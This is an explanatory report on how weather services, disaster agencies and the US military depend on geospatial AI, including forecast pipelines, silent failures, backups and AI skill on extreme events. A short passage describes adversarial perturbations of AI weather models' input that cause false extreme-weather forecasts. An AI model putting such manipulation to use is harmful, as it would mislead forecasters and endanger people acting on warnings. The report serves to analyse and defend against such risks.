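# Dependence on geospatial AI in weather, disaster and military systems, and what happens when it fails or is manipulated

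## What is geospatial AI, and what does it mean to depend on it?

Geospatial AI is the use of machine learning on data tied to places on Earth, such as satellite images, weather observations, maps and positions. Weather services use it to forecast storms, disaster agencies to map floods and damaged buildings, and armed forces to find and rank targets. Some systems do a single job, such as predicting a hurricane's path. Others build on a geospatial foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on Earth observation data and that many users then adapt to their own tasks. In both cases, the process starts with an instrument collecting data and ends with a person making a decision, and a fault at any step, including in the AI model, can lead to a bad decision.

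### From sensor to warning: Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour (295 km/h), tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives a preliminary count of 45 deaths and $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica, and 93 deaths across the Caribbean. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, where Reinhart works, had forecasts from both conventional and AI models that week.

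Weather forecasts start with measurements. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The satellites record radiation, from which software infers temperature and humidity. For hurricanes, aircraft add readings from inside the storm. On 27 October 2025, an Air Force Reserve plane found that Hurricane Melissa's central pressure had dropped to about 906 millibars. A dropsonde, an instrument package that falls through the storm, pointed to surface winds of 155 knots, while the wind at flight level suggested 145. The forecaster settled on 150, according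 to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26* (2025).

Space agencies then calibrate the satellite measurements and send them over dedicated high-speed networks, and much of the data enters ECMWF's system within hours.

At this point the measurements are patchy, contain errors and rarely fall on the regular grid of points that a forecasting model needs. Data assimilation produces that grid by taking a recent short forecast for the present moment, called the "background", and correcting it with new observations. For example, the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* describes estimating the atmosphere at 12:00 by correcting the six-hour forecast that started at 06:00 with the 12:00 observations. Britain's Met Office repeats the process every six hours for its global model and every hour for its detailed model of the UK.

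The size of the correction depends on how far the forecasters trust each ingredient. For a single temperature, with a background value x_b, an observation y, and error variances σ_b² and σ_o², the standard estimate is

x_a = x_b + [σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)] × (y − x_b)

Suppose the background is 20 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 23 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. The weight on the correction is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the estimate is 22.4 °C. An operational centre solves a much larger version of this problem for the whole atmosphere at once. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, adjusts the short forecast to fit observations spread over space and time, subject to physical laws. The resulting grid is called the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

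A model then computes the weather for the following days. For Melissa, Google DeepMind's AI model produced an ensemble, a set of 50 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. On 25 October, roughly 40 of the 50 had the storm reaching Category 5, the top of the scale. The National Hurricane Center forecaster on duty noted this but wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet", because the track was still uncertain. The center later forecast Category 5, nearly three days before landfall. Reinhart reports that the center's intensity forecasts for Melissa up to four days ahead had smaller errors than those of any model it consulted, so the human forecasters were improving on the models' output.

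The National Hurricane Center in Miami serves nearly 30 countries, but each country's own weather service decides what to tell its public. Jamaica's service raised its hurricane watch to a warning on the evening of 24 October, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica upgraded from hurricane watch to hurricane warning* (2025), and local officials organised evacuations. Google DeepMind's own account, *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026), credits its AI model with part of the extra time those officials had.

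A damage map follows the same chain, except that image processing replaces data assimilation. A satellite photographs a city after an earthquake and sends the image to a ground station. Software aligns it with an older picture, a model marks the buildings that seem to have collapsed, and a relief coordinator uses the map to decide where to send crews. The sensors for a target list may be drones, satellites and radio receivers. Software assigns coordinates to their data, a model picks out and ranks possible military objects, and a commander decides which ones to attack.

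### Physics-based models and AI weather models

A conventional, physics-based model starts from the analysis and solves the equations of atmospheric motion to forecast the weather. Each run needs a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same sort of grid, but instead of solving equations it uses a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. It computes the state a few hours ahead, takes that output as its new input, and repeats. Training the model takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes little. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that a 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one of the company's chips. This speed meant that in 2026 the company could offer 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone instead of 50.

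The past weather data comes mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1940. To produce this reanalysis, ECMWF ran decades of old observations through one fixed data assimilation system, so that software improvements would not cause jumps in the record. That consistency makes ERA5 good training data. ERA5 is also a product of a physics-based model, which filled the gaps where observations were sparse.

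So AI weather models depend on physics-based ones for their education. Almost all of them also depend on physics-based data assimilation for their daily starting point, as Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, point out. This is the expensive part that AI has not yet replaced: at ECMWF, assimilation takes roughly 40% of the computing in the daily forecasting operation. Gupta and colleagues, from the chip maker NVIDIA, the US weather agency NOAA and the research organisation MITRE, built a neural network that goes straight from observations to an analysis in under a second. The difficulty lies in accuracy. They describe forecast error as growing exponentially,

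error after time t ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

where λ is the natural growth rate of errors in the atmosphere and δλ is what an imperfect model adds. In practice errors roughly double each day, so an analysis with twice the error should cost about a day of forecast range. Their results fit this fairly well. They estimate that current AI-made analyses, including their own, have about twice the error of ERA5, and forecasts from their analysis lost a little less than a day. That may sound tolerable, but by their reckoning conventional forecasting needed about a decade of work to gain a day.

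The newest operational systems rely less on analyses but still use them. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that supplements ECMWF's analysis with raw satellite images every hour, because the latest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. Some researchers are trying to forecast from observations alone.

These models learned from ERA5, but it appears about five days late, so a live forecast has to start from some other analysis. ECMWF's current analysis comes from a newer version of its system and has a grid of about 9 km, against about 31 km for ERA5. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, ran four AI models on 24 dates in 2023 and found that errors were generally larger when the forecast started from the US analysis than when it started from ERA5. They scored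 every forecast against ERA5, which favours the ERA5 start somewhat. Developers can reduce the mismatch with extra training on operational analyses, as ECMWF did for a model that forecasts several weeks ahead, but *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes that this ties the model's skill to that particular source.

### A test for dependence

An agency's dependence on a system or component can be judged by what would get worse without it, how fast, and for whom. By this test, an agency can use a system every day without depending on it, or depend heavily on a component that few of its staff have heard of.

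ECMWF's researchers already run a version of this test by comparing forecasts made with and without a given type of observation. They find that microwave measurements and radio occultation matter particularly for large-scale temperature and humidity. Radio occultation uses the delay of signals from satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS, so weather forecasts depend a little on navigation satellites. Without data assimilation, Modigliani and colleagues write, forecasts would soon be little better than a guess from the local climate.

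For hurricane tracks the loss has a number. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as

skill (%) = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

where e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b the error of a baseline, CLIPER5. This simple statistical model works from a storm's present motion and the behaviour of past storms, and uses nothing about the current atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season the center's official forecasts had a skill of 72% at 48 hours, meaning that their error was 28% of the baseline's. A center with nothing but CLIPER5 would have been wrong by about three and a half times as much.

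Losing only Google's model would have mattered far less. In that season, its track forecasts were slightly more accurate than the official ones up to 72 hours ahead, while the official forecasts were more accurate than the usual blends of other models. This comparison is imperfect because the forecasters were consulting Google's model when they made the official forecasts. How much users would lose without a model can also change quickly, and it grows as the model improves, even if nobody ever decided to rely on it. Up to 6 September 2026, Google's model was more accurate than every other public track model and the official forecast across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

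The center issues a forecast every six hours and can keep doing so through a short gap in model output. The main US physics-based model is routinely late. Its 12:00 run is ready at about 16:00, an hour after the forecast goes out, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's observed position and strength. They can use runs up to 12 hours old. One missed run makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but after a longer outage they have to forecast without the model.

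When a model fails, who suffers depends on who has alternatives. The center in Miami has many other models it can use. A small island's weather service that relies on Miami's forecast inherits any errors in it, and the families deciding whether to leave their homes are even further removed from the source of the error.

### Loss of service, silent failure and deception

The simplest kind of failure is loss of service, as when a satellite feed stops or a forecast file never arrives. The 2025 season was the first in which the center used AI models in live operations, and Cangialosi and colleagues report that some were not consistently available on time. Losing service is a nuisance and can be a disaster, but users can see that something is missing and use something else.

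A system fails silently when it keeps giving plausible but wrong output. AI weather models can fail this way because they will compute a forecast from almost any complete grid of numbers. Seo and colleagues deliberately started Microsoft's Aurora model from the average weather for the month and hour, a grid with almost no information about the actual day. Aurora still produced ten-day forecasts, with large errors. In an operations room, the equivalent would be a stale or damaged analysis file in the correct format. Google's team found a milder case while developing WeatherNext 3. One output, a measure of sunlight at the ground, was substantially worse than they expected, so they withheld it.

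Silent failures are the hardest to notice because no output is missing and no alarm sounds. The real weather exposes the error only days later, after people have acted on the forecast. Even then, one bad forecast proves little, since good systems also produce them, and only an average over many cases can show that a system is broken. Those averages can also be misleading. Meteorologists usually score their models against ERA5 and the operational analyses, which only approximate the true atmosphere, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) acknowledges. A model that has learned ERA5's errors will therefore not be marked down for them when it is scored against ERA5.

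Deliberate deception means feeding the system false input, or altering the system itself, to cause a chosen error. In computer experiments reported in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), changing about 0.1% of an AI model's input made it predict extreme weather that was not coming. A small change chosen to cause a large error is called an adversarial perturbation. To the forecaster, a successful deception looks just like a silent failure, but an opponent picks the moment when an error will do the most harm. Unlike an accidental fault, deception also involves a motive and may leave traces, which gives investigators somewhere to start.

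### Backups and weak points

Redundancy is having more than one system for a task. On the morning of Hurricane Melissa's landfall, the National Hurricane Center based its pressure reading of 892 millibars on data from both NOAA and Air Force Reserve aircraft, so it would still have had a measurement if one plane had turned back. A fallback is what people use when the main system fails, usually with some loss of performance. For example, hurricane forecasters use an older model run and shift it to fit the storm.

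Systems are diverse when they fail for different reasons. Two copies of one model are redundant but not diverse, because they make the same mistakes. A physics-based model and an AI model make a better pair. Their errors are of different types, as Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science and operations officer, explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

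A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system. A weather office has one if it runs three AI models that all start from ECMWF's analysis and has no arrangement for getting another. If the analysis does not arrive, all three models stop. If it arrives with an error, all three start from the same wrong atmosphere, and their agreement may reassure the forecaster. Engineers call this second case a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. Hogsett describes AI models as "new, independent guidance", which is fair in that they compute forecasts differently from physics-based models. But an AI model and a physics-based model that start from the same analysis also start with the same errors.

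## How much do weather services, disaster agencies and armed forces rely on it?

By the end of 2026, weather services, disaster agencies and armed forces all used geospatial AI in daily operations, but losing it would hurt some far more than others. The large weather centres run AI models beside physics-based ones and could switch to the physics-based ones almost at once. Flood agencies mostly use AI forecasts to supplement their own, although some countries have few other forecasts. The US military has gone furthest in replacing its older tools, using a command and targeting system called Maven.

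### Weather services

ECMWF began running its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AIFS runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead. ECMWF (2025) estimated that an AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one. An ensemble of 51 AI forecasts followed on 1 July and, according to ECMWF (2025), runs more than 10 times faster than the physics-based ensemble.

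If AIFS stopped working, ECMWF and its 35 member and cooperating states would still have the IFS, its physics-based model. They would lose some accuracy, since AIFS is up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. But the IFS has a finer grid, with points 9 km apart compared with roughly 30 km for AIFS, and ECMWF still calls the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail and processes that link the atmosphere with the ocean.

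A failure of the IFS would be much worse, because AIFS starts from the IFS analysis and would soon fail too. ECMWF's staff encountered this dependence while preparing an IFS upgrade that changed how the model handles sea ice and the exchange between ocean and atmosphere. The upgrade altered the analysis, which made the existing AIFS perform worse. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team retrained AIFS with five months of trial data from the new system. A final round of training on the new data alone worked badly, so they mixed it with older data. The upgraded IFS and the retrained AIFS both went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF (2026) told its users that the next IFS upgrade will very probably need a new AIFS as well.

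ECMWF (2026) announced that it also stopped running other developers' AI models in real time with that upgrade, so anyone who relied on those runs had to find another source. Its researchers are trying to make forecasts less dependent on the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts directly from observations, within minutes of their arrival. Two versions run every day, using observations from the same processing system that feeds the IFS, so a fault in that system could still affect both the prototype and the IFS.

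In the United States, NOAA put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single forecast and AIGEFS makes 31. HGEFS pools those 31 with another 31 from NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS. According to *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* (CBS News, 2025), a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing needed by the GFS, NOAA's main physics-based model. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS that the agency does not intend to replace the old models with the new ones.

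Part of that saving comes from a coarser grid. AIGFS has points about 28 km apart, and the GFS about 13 km. Halving the grid spacing of a physics-based model takes roughly eight times the computing, because it doubles the number of points in each horizontal direction and the number of time steps. By this rule, a GFS as coarse as AIGFS would need a tenth of its present computing, so AIGFS would use about 30 times less computing at equal resolution, rather than 300 times less. NOAA's developers compared the ensembles at equal resolution, and *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIGEFS needed about 9% of the computing of GEFS. NOAA's percentages also leave out the computing used for training.

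Even a tenfold saving might tempt a government to retire its physics-based model. NOAA could not currently do this without depriving its AI models of input, because AIGEFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based GEFS. NOAA also needed outside help to build its AI models. Its developers made AIGFS by retraining GraphCast, an older Google DeepMind model, on NOAA's analyses and ECMWF's data.

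If the AI models failed, NOAA's forecasters would notice it most in HGEFS, which pools AI forecasts with those from GEFS. Wang and colleagues found the pooled forecasts better than either set alone for all the main atmospheric variables, so losing the AI forecasts would mean going back to a somewhat worse ensemble. The exception is hurricane strength, which GEFS predicts better on its own.

Hurricane forecasters would find it harder to do without Google's AI model. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle, in early October 2026, Google's model had predicted the right stretch of coast from the start, while conventional models had initially sent the storm towards southeastern Louisiana. The National Hurricane Center blends the best conventional and AI models, and its blend predicted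 the storm's strength more accurately than Google's model did. Without Google's model, the center's early forecasts might have pointed too far west, leaving some people in Florida less time to prepare.

Small weather services have fewer choices. AI models need so little computing power that a country without a supercomputer can run its own global forecasts, which makes it more independent. But it still has to download an analysis of the current state of the atmosphere, and ECMWF notes that the vast majority of AI weather systems use ECMWF's. If ECMWF stopped supplying it, the country would need an analysis from another centre, and possibly a retrained model to go with it.

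### Disaster agencies

Google publishes free flood forecasts for more than 150 countries on its Flood Hub website. According to Google Research, the forecasts reach up to 7 days ahead for rivers and 24 hours for flash floods in cities. Google built the newer flash flood forecasts by having AI process news reports (Wittenberg, 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*).

These countries depend on Flood Hub to varying degrees. During the 2024 floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, Google and the Geological Service of Brazil added more than 200 locations there to Flood Hub. Google's *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting* describes the result as an additional source of information for the authorities. The Geological Service runs its own flood warning systems, so the state would still have had official warnings without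 Google, but less detailed information.

In a pilot project in Bangladesh, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to send people cash before a flood arrived, village by village, Diaz and Royz report. Aid agencies there usually decide such payments by district, a much larger area. If the forecasts stopped, GiveDirectly could go back to paying by district, but more of the money would probably go to people whose homes stayed dry. A forecast that wrongly showed no flood would be worse, because the village would get nothing in advance.

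A country with few river gauges and no flood service of its own may have no alternative as detailed as Google's Flood Hub, and Google decides whether to continue the service. The nearest substitute is the European Union's Global Flood Awareness System, which is also free and covers the world, but local officials would have to learn to read it, ideally before a flood. Governments can feed Google's forecasts directly into their own warning systems, but they have to apply for access, which Google Research limits mainly to non-commercial use.

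AI mainly helps fire agencies detect wildfires sooner. Since 2023, Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, has used software that scans images from more than 1,000 cameras for smoke and alerts dispatchers. If the software failed, the agency would still have the cameras, its aircraft and emergency calls from the public. But it would tend to learn later about fires that start at night or far from any road, and early notice is most valuable for those fires.

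After the earthquakes of February 2023, Microsoft gave Turkey's disaster agency AI-based estimates of building damage in four cities. Trained analysts can also map damage by comparing satellite images by eye, as the EU's Copernicus Emergency Management Service has done for years. This takes longer, and a few hours matter a great deal in the first days after an earthquake, when people may still be alive under the rubble.

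Some disaster response also relies on military software. The US armed forces have used Maven for disaster relief (Army War College, 2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to the National Guard Bureau, whose troops help after hurricanes and fires.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is a map-based command system that the data company Palantir supplies to the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video automatically. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into the system. It can combine drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account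 access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records and supply data.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in a live image. In the same program, an officer selects the target, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. In late 2024 Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude, which let commanders generate lists of targets ranked by importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

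The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). By March, every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for a region or function, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO allies also use it. The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level from 1 October.

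The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is better evidence of reliance than user numbers, which mainly show access. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Over the first 38 days they struck 13,000, or about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credits Maven with helping to make this possible. These figures measure speed, not whether the targets were the right ones, and on the first day a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. They also don't show that AI ran the war, which a former senior defence official denied in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

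In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that they matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between different operations, and an exercise is easier than a war. But if the ratio is even roughly right, a headquarters that loses Maven cannot keep up the same pace by returning to the old methods, because it no longer has the staff they required.

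The military may also no longer have its old systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. The number is imprecise, and "replaced" may not mean that the older systems were shut down. In March Stanley had described how Maven combined the contents of eight or nine systems in one display. If the older systems still run behind that display, staff could go back to carrying information from screen to screen, but if the military has shut them down, this fallback is gone. The Army names one older system, the Command Post Computing Environment, whose tasks it wants Maven to automate. It is also preparing an eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.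 Fewer officers will know how to do their job without Maven as more of them learn it on the system.

Reliance varies within the military. Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that Maven was one of several tools it used, and that it had no concerns about disruption while the Pentagon reorganised the programme. Most other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon, which also declined, citing operational security. In August, sources cautioned DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence of Maven moving beyond fragmented deployments.

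The Pentagon's reliance on Maven is growing. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, a permanent programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon has since extended Maven to supplies, readiness and budgeting. An outage would therefore affect the offices that track ammunition as well as the officers who choose targets.

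### Electricity, aviation, farming and insurance

Many people depend on AI forecasts indirectly. Grid operators must estimate how much wind and solar power they will get over the next hours and days, and a bad estimate forces them to buy replacement power at short notice. ECMWF promotes AIFS to the renewable energy sector for its forecasts of sunlight and of wind at turbine height, and lists power pricing, insurance and shipping as other possible uses. These are the users ECMWF hopes to serve, but its promotion is weak evidence of who has switched to AIFS. A grid operator that loses AIFS can use the same quantities from the IFS if its software can read them.

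Aviation relies more on physics-based models than on AI, so losing an AI model would barely affect a flight plan. Airlines plan fuel and routes with global wind forecasts from two official centres, in London and Washington, which have long produced them with such models from the Met Office and NOAA. If NOAA's model, the GFS, failed, airlines would have to rely on the London centre's forecasts.

Farmers can be more exposed. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would begin, which researchers had produced by blending AIFS with a Google model and historical data. Farmers who plant too early can lose their seed if the rain then stops. The farmers who got these texts have no practical way to check which model a forecast came from or to switch to another.

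A short outage would harm insurers least, because they set most of their prices from long records of past losses and need daily forecasts mainly to move claims staff and warn customers before a storm. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) reported on NOAA's new models, so the industry is at least paying attention to them.

### What would replace each system

The times in this table are estimates based on how each system works and who staffs it, not measured switchovers.

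| System | Main users | What would replace it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | ECMWF's 35 member and cooperating states; energy companies; farmers, through their governments | The physics-based IFS | At once for forecasters; hours or days for companies that must adapt their software |
| ECMWF's analysis | AIFS and most other AI weather models | An analysis from the US or another centre | Hours with an existing connection; months if the model needs retraining |
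| AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS | US forecasters | The physics-based GFS and GEFS | At once, though each forecast takes longer to run |
| Google's hurricane model | National Hurricane Center and the countries it serves | The other models in the center's blend | By the next six-hourly forecast |
| Flood Hub | Local authorities, aid agencies and the public | A national flood service, or the EU's global system | At once where staff already use one; otherwise weeks or longer |
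| Smoke detection | Cal Fire | Staff watching the cameras, aircraft and emergency calls | At once, but with later detection of some fires |
| AI damage maps | Disaster agencies and relief groups | Analysts comparing images by eye; surveys on the ground | Hours to days |
| Maven Smart System | More than 100,000 US military users; NATO allies | Older separate systems and much larger staffs | Hours or days for systems that still run; months or more to rebuild the staff |

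## When do AI weather models fail without anyone attacking them?

AI weather models are most likely to fail when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. They then tend to underestimate how hot, cold or windy it will be, and the forecast still looks normal. Newer models have greatly reduced this problem for heatwaves, but many still underestimate hurricane winds. A model can also get worse when its input data change, for example because a satellite instrument drifts, although researchers have tested this far less.

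### Why training smooths out extremes

During training, software compares each forecast with what happened and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Developers of earlier AI weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, mostly used the squared error, which counts one 10-degree miss as much as a hundred 1-degree misses. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which may not itself be a possible outcome.

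Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. The town it hits will have winds of 50 metres per second and the other town 10. A model that always picks town A is right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 40² = 800. A model that forecasts 30 for both towns is always wrong by 20, so its average squared error is 20² = 400. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours forecasting winds below hurricane strength for both towns, even though one of them will get a major hurricane. The same thing happens with storm tracks. If a storm will pass either 100 km west or 100 km east of an island, the average track runs straight over the island.

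Newer, probabilistic models produce many forecasts instead of one, and their developers train them differently. For WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, Google used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two random draws from the set of forecasts, E means the average, and a lower score is better. In town A, a single forecast of 30 scores 20, while a set of forecasts split evenly between 50 and 10 scores 20 − 10 = 10. The model therefore scores better by keeping both possibilities, including the dangerous one. Google's GenCast reaches a similar result through diffusion, a method that turns random noise into one possible weather state at a time.

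Besides averaging, gaps and errors in the training data can also make forecasts too weak. A network learns from examples, so it has little basis for predicting a heatwave hotter than all of them, whereas a physics-based model solves the same equations at 45 °C as at 35 °C. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of hurricanes. A model that imitated ERA5 perfectly would therefore underestimate them too.

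### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for this weakness in real forecasts. For each land grid point and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period, and counted any 2020 value beyond those limits as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave accounts for many of these because it covers many grid points. They repeated the test for 2018.

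Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with the AI models GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, which was developed by a team in Shanghai. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. Across the four models and up to ten days ahead, the charts show typical temperature errors of roughly 1 to 4 °C for all weather and 1 to 8 °C for heat records. Typical wind errors were about 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second for all weather and 1 to 7 metres per second for wind records.

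The AI forecasts were generally too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the old record. HRES was far less affected. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Zhang works, concluded in *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that warnings may therefore come too late or not at all.

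Other statisticians have challenged the comparison. Scoring only record-breaking days rewards a model that predicts records too often, because it leaves out false alarms, which happen on other days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of it, so they also scored cases in which the forecasts exceeded the old record. HRES still outperformed GraphCast, but on a much smaller sample.

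*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. HRES is a single simulation, which can overshoot or undershoot, while GraphCast's output estimates the mean of the possible outcomes. When a record was broken, HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. So HRES does well on records partly because it isn't an average, which doesn't make it the better forecast overall.

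*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* rescored the same three AI models and HRES for 2020 after converting each forecast into probabilities, based on what actually happened when the model gave higher or lower numbers. If a model's 36 °C usually means 39 °C, this method corrects for that. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, even for records. But the correction used outcomes from the same year, which no forecaster has in advance, and someone reading the raw AI forecasts would still have expected too little heat.

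Smoothing probably doesn't explain all of Zhang and colleagues' findings. It should reduce accuracy most many days ahead, when the outcome is very uncertain, but HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested WeatherNext 2 and GenCast against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical correction like those many weather services apply. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

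| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error of the ensemble mean on records | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C | Baseline |
| The same, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 24% |

The physics-based ensemble missed records completely about two to five times as often as the AI ensembles. Its forecasts were too similar to one another, and the statistical correction fixed most of that. But the corrected version predicted almost 40% more records than occurred, while the two AI models predicted about the right number.

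These results depend somewhat on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5, much of the AI models' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble was better on some measures. The AI models were ahead again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but they still missed 50–52% of records completely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid square covers hundreds of square kilometres, and a thermometer inside it can read much higher than the square's average. Forecasts for a single town are therefore likely to miss more records than the table suggests.

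The test covered one year and one variable, and the study leaves open whether AI models have trouble beyond their training data. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspect probabilistic models do, and are now testing them. Neither study covers extreme rainfall, as Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) should make such gaps easier to fill, because it gives developers a shared set of damaging events for testing both AI and physics-based models.

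### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Record-breaking weather is an imperfect test of whether a model can go beyond its training, because record days differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA. The removed storms served as artificial "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

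Researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. For another, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. That also cut the training data by a quarter, so they trained a control version on data that kept all the strong storms but had a quarter removed at random. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

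In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour (140 km/h) in 24 hours. With strong storms in the training data, almost all of the 255 forecasts predicted pressure below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. Without those storms, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 for all five days. The pattern was the same across the 20 storms. The control version, which was also trained on less data, did about as well as the full one, so the failure came from the missing storms.

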